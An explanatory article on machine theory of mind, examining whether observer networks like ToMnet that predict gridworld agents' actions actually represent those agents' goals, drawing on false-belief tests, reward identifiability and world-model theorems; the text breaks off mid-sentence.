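# Machine theory of mind: do networks that predict others' actions represent their goals?

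## Predicting an action and representing a goal

Machine theory of mind is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds systems to model other agents, whether people, animals or programs. Many of these systems are neural networks trained on records of behaviour to predict what an agent will do next from what it has done so far. Some predict very well, but it is less clear what they have learned in order to do so. Such a network might contain something that stands for what the agent wants, or it might have learned patterns of movement that happen to give the right answer.

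### Theory of mind and false belief

The term "theory of mind" comes from psychology. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it for the capacity to attribute purposes, beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others. They were asking whether chimpanzees understand a human actor's purposes. They called this capacity a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. They also described the main rival explanation, association, in which the animal recognises a familiar sequence of events and supplies the next step. They thought the two explanations were compatible, with expectations resting on association in highly familiar situations and on theory in new ones.

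The best-known test of theory of mind concerns belief. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner for a study of autistic children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that these questions help to rule out a lucky guess. Leslie (2000) points out that a correct prediction has to account for both Sally's desire for the marble and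 her belief about its location.

Yet a child could also say "the basket" after noticing only that people look for things where they left them, without considering anyone's beliefs. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computation, which such a test can't separate. They draw an analogy to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, but we would not have to conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that children pass in the same way.

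### Agents, observers and players

Most experiments on observer networks take place in a gridworld, a rectangular grid on which an agent moves one cell at a time among walls and coloured objects. A *state* is a complete arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position, and an *action* is a move. The agent's *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Its *reward function* specifies how much the agent gains or loses from each outcome.

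An agent's policy lists what it does in each state. Its reward function, together with the layout, lets one work out what a good planner would do in any state, including states that nobody has yet observed. Suppose the pink object is worth 1 point and the green one 0.2, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends only when the agent takes an object. If pink is six steps away and green two, taking pink yields 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and taking green yields 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18, so an agent that plans well walks to pink. If each step instead subtracts 0.5, the totals become −2 and −0.8, and the agent does better to take green. In tasks this simple, the reward function amounts to the agent's goal.

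Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced the observer network ToMnet in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Some of the agents it observed could see only the 5 × 5 grid cells around them. If objects swap places outside that area, the agent keeps acting on outdated information about where they are, as Sally does in the Sally-Anne false-belief test.

An *observer network* watches such an agent and predicts its behaviour without acting itself. It may see the whole grid, but it isn't given the agent's reward function or policy. A playing agent, by contrast, predicts others in order to choose its own moves, which change what they do next. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function from the history of interaction to a prediction of some property, such as the agent's next action, type or current goal. This practice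 is usually called *opponent modelling*, a name from early work on competitive games such as chess, but it also covers modelling partners. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, agents play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A network estimates how likely it is that the partner has each of a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the estimates help the player coordinate.

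### The agent that goes left

Suppose an agent on a grid walks to a pink object in every episode. The pink object is always on the left, and a green object is always on the right. One observer learns that the agent goes left, and another learns that it goes to the pink object. Their predictions are identical as long as the layout stays the same, so no amount of further data of this kind can distinguish them. If the objects swap places, the first observer still predicts that the agent will go left, while the second predicts that it will go right.

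*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts for machines a 1998 infant study by Amanda Woodward. Woodward showed babies a hand that kept reaching for one of two toys, always in the same place, and then swapped the toys' positions. The swap is a *transfer test*, a situation in which two explanations that fit the training data equally well predict different actions.

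A third observer in the example has learned "it goes where it believes the pink object to be". To distinguish this observer from the other two, we need one swap that the agent sees and one that it doesn't. The table gives each observer's prediction for the agent's first move.

| What the observer has learned | Pink on the left, as always | Swap in the agent's view | Swap behind the agent's back |
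|---|---|---|---|
| It goes left | left | left | left |
| It goes to the pink object | left | right | right |
| It goes where it believes the pink object to be | left | right | left |

If the agent wants the pink object and did not see the swap, it will still go left. The observer that has learned only the agent's habit predicts this correctly, while the one that tracks the agent's goal but not its belief does not. So a correct answer on a false-belief test is, by itself, weak evidence that an observer represents anything beyond habit.

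### What an accurate predictor may contain

The observer that predicts "left" relies on a *behavioural regularity*, a learned link from observable situations and past actions to future actions, with no variable for what the agent wants or believes. The simplest form is a table of frequencies. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player predicts the other's next move from how often the other has made each move before. More elaborate tables make the frequencies depend on recent events, but they grow quickly. Albrecht and Stone note that a table which depends on the last n observations, each with m possible values, may need mⁿ separate distributions. Even without walls, a 5 × 5 grid with one agent and two objects has 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the standard objection to pure look-up, which is that a multiplication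 table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

Behavioural regularities are seldom rigid. Some methods predict from the most similar past cases, and even "it goes left" generalises over many episodes. "It moves towards pink" can also be just a behavioural regularity if the observer has only met one agent, since it links a visible feature to a move. The difference between such a regularity and a represented goal starts to matter when agents want different things, or when a wall forces an agent to walk away from its object in order to reach it.

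A *goal variable* handles those cases more efficiently. In the example it needs only two values, pink and green, and the observer sets it from the agent's past choices. To predict the agent's next step, the observer must combine the variable with the current layout, and it can use the same computation to do this for every agent it meets.

The richest possibility is an explicit model of an agent that plans from beliefs and desires. Besides the goal, this model has a *belief variable*, an internal state that stands for how the agent takes the world to be, which can differ from how the world is. One way to use such a model is *inverse planning*, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible for a planner. In symbols, P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal). Suppose two objects are equally likely goals at first, and a planner steps left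 with probability 0.9 if it wants the left object and 0.1 if it wants the right one. One step left then raises the probability of the left-hand goal from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A predictor could also use its own reasoning as the model of the planner, instead of a separate theory. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) describes an old version of this idea from psychology, called simulation, in which people predict others by running their own reasoning from the other person's position.

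### When an internal state counts as a goal variable

Researchers examine a network's *internal activations* to find out which of these it contains. Activations are the numerical values that the network's units compute for each input on the way to an output. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable from those values, such as whether the agent is after pink or green. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that this doesn't establish that the network uses the information, since activations can retain information from earlier processing that later computation ignores.

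A probe can also recover the goal from a network that stores only something correlated with it. In the running example, suppose that half the agents want pink and half want green, and that pink is always on the left. A network that stores only which side the agent went to then has complete information about the goal. The usual measure is mutual information, I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S), where G is the goal, S is the side and H is uncertainty in bits. The goal starts with one bit of uncertainty and knowing the side leaves none, so S carries the full bit and a probe could read the goal from it without error. If the objects' positions are instead random in every episode, the side the agent last chose carries no information about the goal.

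To count as a "goal variable", a state must therefore meet stricter conditions than success with a probe. It must change when an agent seeking the green object replaces one seeking the pink object. It must stay the same whether an agent with a given goal goes straight across the grid or round a wall. It must combine with layouts that are new to the network to produce the right prediction for each. It must also affect the prediction. Testing this requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. Switching the state from pink to green should turn the predicted path towards the green object.

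These conditions are close to Yetman's general account of representation. On that account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism. Yetman says these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary, so a network that fails one of them might still represent goals in a looser way.

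None of this requires the network to have a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests "models" and "goals" as less loaded counterparts of "beliefs" and "desires", and allows that even a thermostat may have a goal in this thin sense. An observer can also represent another agent's goal, such as pursuing pink, without having that goal itself.

### The main positions

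Some researchers expect goal variables to emerge when a network learns to predict. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave ToMnet no formula for how agents plan and did not require it to infer reward functions explicitly, but they found the agents' preferences easy to read in its internal summaries of past behaviour. They also concluded that an understanding of false belief can arise just from observing competent agents that see only part of their world.

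Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) instead build beliefs and preferences into the network as separate variables. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, they argue that a purely statistical predictor cannot predict what people would do if their beliefs or preferences were different. Their network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian will go to. One part estimates what the pedestrian likes, another estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open, and a third predicts the destination from only those estimates and the current path. The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as training labels. An experimenter can overwrite an estimate and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues substituted a different preference, the predicted destinations shifted to match. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's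 beliefs, its predicted probability fell, though in a complex way. A comparison network trained on the same labels, but not limited to predicting from the estimates and path, predicted about as well, so the advantage of the structured network was that its beliefs and preferences could be edited. The researchers concede that without such labels, one could not distinguish a network that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of them.

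A more sceptical camp thinks that rules about behaviour explain most of the successes. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk argue that a chimpanzee can form a category such as "threat display", learn that charging tends to follow it, and act accordingly without any concept of anger or intention. Its correct predictions therefore don't settle whether it also thinks about mental states. Critics of language models reason similarly. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which models solved standard false-belief stories but failed when experimenters changed the stories slightly, which some critics attribute to shallow heuristics.

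## What mathematics says about when prediction needs a goal variable

An observer that predicts an agent's next move has the current state s to go on, and the history h of what the agent has done so far. If the agents it meets differ only in their goals, the ideal prediction is

P(a | s, h) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) × P(g | h)

where the sum runs over the possible goals g. The term P(g | h) is the probability that the agent has goal g in view of its history, and P(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent with that goal takes action a in state s. Suppose past episodes make it 90 per cent likely that an agent wants the pink object and 10 per cent likely that it wants the green one. In the present layout, an agent after pink steps left with probability 0.8 and an agent after green does so with probability 0.1. The prediction for "left" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

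The formula assumes that once the goal is fixed, the past doesn't help predict the next move. This assumption fails for an agent that also tends to stay near walls, or that learns as it goes, so g then has to include the habit or the learning as well. Training scores an observer network on the left-hand side of the formula, and g appears only on the right-hand side. Any other computation that produces 0.73 gets the same score, so the score doesn't show that the network contains g.

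### What an ideal predictor must keep

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary T(h) of the history that keeps everything relevant to prediction, so that P(a | s, T(h)) = P(a | s, h) for every action and every state. An ideal predictor can compute T(h) and discard the rest of the history. Whenever the formula above holds, the list of probabilities P(g | h) is a sufficient statistic.

The smallest summary of an agent's history that allows ideal prediction doesn't always track the agent's goal. The summary has to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different predictions in some state that the observer will meet. Otherwise it can merge them, even if they point to different goals. Suppose a pink object and a green object always lie side by side at the end of one corridor, and the observer only has to predict moves along the corridor. Then no prediction depends on which object the agent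 wants, and an ideal predictor can ignore the agent's preference. Whether ideal prediction requires tracking goals therefore depends on the agents and the layouts.

### When counts are enough

The simplest agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues used have no goals. Such an agent takes each of five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with a fixed probability, whatever the layout. The five probabilities are drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a total of 1 at random. When the distribution's parameter α is small, most agents favor a single action and take it nearly every time, while a large α makes them mix their actions more evenly.

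If an observer has seen N actions, of which n_a were action a, the ideal prediction is

P(a | h) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

α works like a number of imaginary earlier sightings of each action. Before any real sighting, each of the five actions has probability 1/5. After one sighting of "left", the predicted probability of "left" is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, for α = 0.01 and 4/16, or 0.25, for α = 3. After five sightings, all of "left", the predictions rise to 0.99 and 0.40.

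The five counts are therefore a sufficient statistic. Ten past actions can occur in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different sequences but yield only 1,001 different sets of counts, and none of the counts is a goal. ToMnet's predictions for these agents came close to the ideal values, so a network can predict almost perfectly and generalise to new agents without anything that could reasonably be called a goal variable. Saying that an agent which always moves left "wants to go left" only renames its policy, since the supposed goal leads to the same move in every layout.

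### When a goal saves work

Unlike the random agents, some agents walk to a favourite among four objects. In an 11 × 11 grid without walls, the objects can be arranged in 121 × 120 × 119 × 118 = 203,889,840 ways, or about 204 million. The agent can stand on any of the remaining 117 cells, so there are almost 24 billion states. The agent's favourite has only four possible values, which is two bits of information.

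A goal variable and a path-finding procedure reduce what the observer must store in different ways. The goal variable compresses the history, since the observer retains only which object the agent prefers and not the earlier layouts or routes. The path-finding procedure compresses the layouts, because it works out a direction from the positions of things instead of looking one up. The procedure needs the goal variable to supply a destination, and an observer with only the goal variable would still need a table of about 95 billion entries, one for each combination of state and preferred object.

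Inverse planning also needs few observations to infer the value of the goal variable here. If an agent takes its favourite object in 85 per cent of episodes and each of the other three in 5 per cent, seeing it choose the pink object twice raises the probability that pink is its favourite from 0.25 to 0.99.

This is a reason to expect compression in varied environments, but it is far from proof that a trained network compresses in this way. The count of 204 million rules out a literal table, but a network can generalise without being either a table or a planner. For example, the rule "get closer to whatever colour it took last time" is as compact as a goal variable with a path-finder, and it makes the same predictions on an open grid. Their predictions differ only where a wall forces a detour, and if such walls are rare in training, learning to handle them reduces the network's error very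 little. If training instead covers only 100 layouts with a fixed starting cell, a table of first moves has just 400 entries, and a network could probably memorise those more easily than it could learn to find paths.

### A cached policy, a successor representation and a planner

Predictors that agree on the training data can be classified by the changes under which they stay accurate. A *cached policy* stores a move for each state. A *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the expected discounted number of future visits to each state s′ when an agent starts in s and follows a given policy. A visit t steps ahead counts γᵗ, for some discount γ between 0 and 1, so M(s, s′) = E[Σ_t γᵗ × 1(s_t = s′)], where 1(s_t = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The value of starting from s is the sum, over all states s′, of M(s, s′) times the reward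 in s′. A planner stores a map of the environment and a goal, and searches for a route each time it makes a prediction.

Suppose the left corridor at a fork leads to pink in two steps and the right corridor leads to green in two. Pink is worth 1 to the agent, green is worth 0.2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For a first step to the left, the successor representation contains 0.9² = 0.81 expected discounted visits to pink and none to green. For a first step to the right, it contains 0.81 to green and none to pink. Left is therefore worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and right is worth 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162, so all three predictors predict left.

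Suppose the observer then learns that the agent's tastes have reversed. With the successor representation, the observer only has to multiply the stored visits by the new rewards, which makes left worth 0.162 and right 0.81. The cached policy has no variable for tastes, so the observer can't update it with this information. If the tastes stay the same but the corridors are reconnected so that left leads to green, the stored 0.81 visits to pink are out of date. Only the planner predicts correctly in this case, because it uses the new map.

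| Predictor | What it stores | Agent now prefers green (correct: right) | Corridors swapped, agent still prefers pink (correct: right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | a move for each state | left | left |
| Successor representation | expected visits, with rewards kept separately | right | left |
| Planner with a goal | a map and a goal | right | right |

The successor representation has a list of rewards that changes with the agent's goal, and editing that list changes the prediction. But it can't combine those rewards with a new layout, so it fails one of the conditions for a goal variable. It also can't always handle new rewards, because its expected visits are based on the old policy. If the right-hand corridor forked again and the agent had always taken the branch away from green, the stored number of visits to green would be zero, and no reward for green, however large, would change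 the prediction. Telling all three predictors apart requires transfer tests with changed rewards and others with changed routes.

### Why behaviour does not fix a reward

Even an observer that plans can't recover the exact reward function, because different reward functions produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together reward functions that a given kind of data can't distinguish, however much of it is available. The simplest example is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. An agent that values pink at 10, green at 2 and each step at −0.1 has the same best choices as one that values them at 1, 0.2 and −0.01.

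Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged if all episodes have the same length. But in a grid where the episode ends when the agent takes an object, the constant adds up with each step, so it can change which object the agent chooses. This is why the agent in the earlier example switched from pink to green when the penalty per step rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

A less obvious case is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and define a new reward

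R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are optimal. For example, if Φ is 5 on one doormat cell and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, stepping onto the mat adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward and stepping off subtracts 5. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5 and the two cancel. The same cancellation happens along every route, except for a term that depends only on the starting state and so doesn't affect which route is best. An agent with these added rewards and penalties therefore acts just like an agent without them.

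Noisy behaviour reveals a little more about the rewards. A common model, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage measures how the action compares with the best one and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one of two actions is better by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes it with probability 0.73. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 0.88, so the size of the rewards affects behaviour. But halving β at the same time brings the probability back to 0.73, so an observer who can't see β can't work out the size of the rewards.

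This tradeoff between rewards and reliability is a mild instance of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. An agent that walks to pink may want pink and plan well. It may equally dislike pink and always choose the worst action according to its own reward function. It may also be rewarded for each particular step it takes and never look ahead, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

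Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the odd pairs of planner and reward. Flipping the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the description length, and the fixed rule and the step-by-step rewards each require only a short addition to a description of the policy. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner that it can't get from behaviour.

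This is less of a problem for prediction than it sounds, because Armstrong and Mindermann start from an observer that already predicts the agent perfectly but doesn't know what the agent wants. They also don't show that a predictor without goals would have a short description. The step-by-step rewards are easy to describe only after someone has described the policy, and the shortest description of a policy that covers 204 million arrangements may well contain a path-finder and a setting for "pink".

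At best, then, an observer can represent a planner and a class of reward functions that are equivalent for prediction. How wide that class can be depends on what the observer has to predict. According to Skalse and colleagues, any two reward functions that agree on the data must also agree on the quantity one wants to compute. If pink has always been on the left, "wants pink" and "wants to be on the left" agree on the data but disagree once pink is elsewhere, so a class containing both is too wide. Confusing rewards of 1 and 0.2 with rewards of 10 and 2 doesn't harm prediction, because they differ only in scale. A goal variable with the two values pink and green is enough for many grids, but not for one in which the agent has to weigh a distant pink object against a nearby green one.

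### What competent agents must encode

Another line of work derives what an agent must contain from what it can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) establishes only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. People often quote the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that any good controller of a system has a model of it.

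Their own theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent must do well after every *local intervention*, a change that remaps a variable's values without regard to the other variables (forcing it to one value, for example), and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent is allowed to know which change has occurred. The theorem assumes that the payoff function is known, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Except in a few finely tuned environments, one can then use an optimal agent's choices to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

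Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the reconstruction with a small example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent earns 1 if it guesses a variable A correctly. When another variable B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this number. The experimenter sets B to 0 with probability q, and otherwise forces A to be 1. Guessing 0 earns 0.7q on average, and guessing 1 earns 0.3q + (1 − q). These are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal agent changes its guess there. The experimenter can vary q to find where the agent switches, then calculate 0.7 from that point. An agent with a wrong value for this probability would switch at a different value of q.

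Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned from changed environments to changed goals. Their agent receives instructions made up of sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the depth n. For every instruction up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment must be finite and fully visible, its transition probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P whose error is at most

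√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001.

The proof again makes the agent choose. Suppose an action has an unknown chance, in fact 0.35, of reaching a certain state, and the agent must try it 20 times. Its first move commits it to either "at most k successes" or "more than k". An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7, so the switch point reveals the chance, since 7 out of 20 is 0.35. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next step need not encode the transition probabilities at all.

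Competence at every goal is a severe requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent whose moves depend only on the current state and the instruction cannot meet it if instructions can be arbitrarily deep. They instead guarantee accuracy for one transition at a time, using only instructions that depend on that transition. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101 as before, their error bound is about 0.037, half the earlier one. The agent's implied model may be wrong about transitions that do not pass their test. The test takes the true probability as an input, so it can check the agent's model of a known environment but cannot discover an unknown one. Richens and colleagues found that the requirement can be relaxed somewhat in practice. In a simulated environment with 20 states, their agents failed completely at some instructions, but the average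 error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered deeper ones.

### From world models to the goals of others

Of these theorems, the causal theorem of Richens and Everitt comes closest to showing that a good observer must represent goals, because it covers pure prediction, where a forecast doesn't affect the thing forecast. If an agent's action depends on its goal and on the layout, both causally affect the observer's score for a correct forecast. An observer that forecasts optimally after every local intervention, including those that replace the agent's goal, would have to encode how the action depends on goal and layout together, which is the P(a | s, g) of the predictive formula.

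But the argument applies only if the goal is a separate cause of the action, which is true of a simulated agent with a reward setting in its code but not of the random agents above. The forecasts must also be near-optimal after every intervention, a much wider range of conditions than the layouts and agents in a typical training set. Even then, the argument gives only a policy for each value of the goal, which leaves the reward function as ambiguous as before.

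Extending the theorem to several agents doesn't remove the difficulty. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, dropped the requirement that decisions not affect the environment, and gave conditions under which the full causal model can be recovered from one robust agent's choices. In the two-agent example of their workshop paper, both agents pursue the same payoff, which the experimenter knows in advance, and the other agent is treated as one more random variable with a fixed policy. One can use the causal model to compute what the other agent ought to do, but only because its goal was assumed.

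Something similar happens to the theorem of Richens and colleagues when another player is present. To the agent, the other player is part of the environment. If b is the other player's action, the transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

If a partner in a cooking game goes to the stove 70 per cent of the time, the player faces the same probability of 0.7 whether the partner wants soup or goes there out of habit. A capable player must encode the effects of the partner's policy, but that policy may be only a regularity in behaviour. If the partner learns during play, the probabilities change over time and the theorem no longer applies.

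When a partner's goal varies from game to game, it is a hidden part of the state. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. The extension depends on instructions that refer to the hidden states. Applying it to a partner's goal would mean instructing the agent to bring about a state in which, for example, the partner wants soup. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the partner's goal would have to be able to change during play. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden part of the world if its instructions refer only to what it can observe. Most games reward visible results, such as a delivered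 soup.

Richens and colleagues describe how an environment, a goal and a policy are related. Planning derives the policy from the other two. Their theorem derives the environment from the policy and the goal, which is possible because the experimenter gives the agent its goals. Inverse planning derives the goal from the policy and the environment, and scaling, shaping and unknown planners complicate this derivation. They stress that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model of the environment, not that the agent uses that model to plan. So even where the theorems apply, they concern what one could extract from a system's choices and leave open whether any internal state meets the conditions for a goal variable.

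Changing what an agent's actions achieve can reveal more about its goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would become just as good for it once that action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose an agent takes a long route to pink and picks up a token on a blue cell along the way. If an experimenter offers the same token on the short route and the agent switches routes, it had been taking the long route for the token. An observer that predicts the switch has to distinguish what the agent seeks from the side effects of its actions. Ward and colleagues show that intentions inferred from behaviour match those defined by the agent's beliefs and utility if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.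 An agent that wants the token but is slow to change its habits would stay on the long route, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the token was a side effect.

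## ToMnet: how the observer network works and what its experiments found

Earlier inverse-planning programs used a hand-written model of the agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted an observer that would learn its own model from behaviour, so they built ToMnet, on which a family of later observer networks is based. ToMnet has no built-in planner and no dedicated component for representing a goal, so any planning or goal representation inside it must have come from training.

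### A network in three parts

ToMnet receives each step of an episode as a stack of 11 × 11 grids. One grid marks the walls and another marks the agent. Each kind of object also has its own grid, so the network does not have to distinguish them by color. Other grids encode the agent's action.

The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode τ_j into a short vector f(τ_j) and, in most of the experiments, adds the vectors up:

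e_char = Σ_j f(τ_j)

The sum is the *character embedding*, a list of two or eight numbers. The rest of the network receives nothing else about the agent's past episodes, and an agent with no recorded past gets zeros. Adding suits the job. If an agent's episodes are independent once its goal g is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log P(g | h) = log P(g) + Σ_j log P(τ_j | g) + constant

so each episode contributes a term of its own and their order doesn't matter. The embedding could hold these terms, though nothing in the design makes it do so.

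The *mental state net* reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding, and produces 32 numbers for each cell of the grid, which is more than enough to store a map of where the agent has been or what it has seen. The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the present grid. It outputs the probability of each of the five actions, the probability that the agent will take each object by the end of the episode, and the successor representation, which here is a map of where the agent will spend its time from now on. It produces three of these maps, with discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, which cover roughly the next 2, 10 and 100 steps.

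The object an agent ends up taking is very nearly its goal, so training ToMnet to predict that object gives it a strong hint about the goal. It therefore matters whether ToMnet still sorts agents by goal when it is trained only to predict their next moves.

### Why training on many agents teaches inference

Each training example contains some past episodes of an unlabelled agent and a grid in which the network must predict that agent's behaviour. The network uses the same weights for every agent, so they can store only what the agents have in common. Information specific to one agent has to pass through the embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embeddings to a posterior. This kind of training is called *meta-learning* because the network learns how to learn about a new agent.

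The training loss rewards inference directly. If an observer gives action a the probability q(a), its average loss in state s after history h is

−Σ_a P(a | s, h) log q(a) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

H(P) is the agent's own unpredictability, which no observer can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true probabilities, and it is zero only when q equals P(a | s, h). So a network whose loss is as low as possible makes the same predictions as the predictive formula, and hence as Bayesian inference, even though Bayes' rule isn't programmed into it.

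Learning this takes a lot of data. In all but the simplest experiment, ToMnet trained on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in total. Mao and colleagues cite the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, who compares ToMnet's performance to that of a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

ToMnet's accuracy also depends on whether it trains on different types of agent together or one after another. In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained ToMnet on 32 types of agent that search for a key and a door. When they mixed the types, ToMnet was 88 per cent accurate at identifying the current intention (find, go to or pick up) of agents that search at random. When they introduced the types one after another, starting with the random searchers, accuracy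 on those agents fell to 37 per cent. Much of the drop is probably due to neural networks' tendency to forget what they learned earlier.

### Agents without goals and agents with one

Rabinowitz and colleagues began with random agents, whose action probabilities ignore the layout. They called each setting of the Dirichlet parameter α a "species" and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each. Each network received up to ten single moves by an agent and predicted its first move in a new grid. It did best on the species it had trained on. A ToMnet trained on a mixture of near-deterministic agents (α = 0.01) and erratic ones (α = 3) also adjusted its predictions to the species it was observing. The ideal observer does the same. If the two species are equally common, two identical moves raise the probability that an agent is near-deterministic from 0.5 to 0.79, and two different moves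 lower it to 0.05.

In a two-dimensional embedding, the random agents spread out by their most common action, with those that mostly moved left in one direction and those that mostly moved up in another. These agents have no goals, so an embedding that separates agents neatly is not by itself evidence of a goal variable.

The next agents used value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to find the best route through grids with up to four walls and four objects. Each agent's reward function put nearly all the value on one object, with penalties of 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. Given one complete episode of an agent's behavior, ToMnet predicted the agent's next move, the object it would reach and its path in a new grid. In the paper's examples, these predictions resemble what the agents did.

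In a harder version, ToMnet saw only zero to ten snapshots of an agent, each a single step from a different past episode. Its predictions improved with each additional snapshot. Even with none it did better than chance, because all the agents move out of corners and take the only object within reach. When walls shut an agent that preferred pink into a chamber with the blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take blue, which ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further steps. The rule "it goes to pink" would lead to the wrong prediction here, but every trapped agent in training took the object it could reach, so adding a separate rule for closed chambers would be enough to predict this correctly.

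Rabinowitz and colleagues then plotted the two-number embeddings of 100 planners. The agents clustered by favourite object, with unobserved agents in the middle, even when ToMnet had been trained only to predict next moves. Because the objects' positions are random, storing the direction of a step could not produce these clusters. To group an agent that steps left towards the pink object with one that steps up towards it, the network must relate each step to the object in that direction. Of the paper's results, this embedding is the closest to a goal variable, because it changes with the agent's favourite object but stays much the same across layouts, and the prediction net combines it with layouts that were almost certainly not in its training data.

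Still, on open grids, a rule that the agent moves closer to its favourite colour makes the same predictions, and the published averages combine grids with and without detours.

In a last variation, one agent in five paid 0.5 per step instead of 0.01, and so nearly always took the nearest object. That makes a short walk ambiguous. If an ordinary agent's favourite happens to be the nearest of the four objects a quarter of the time, an agent that takes the nearest object has a high step cost with probability

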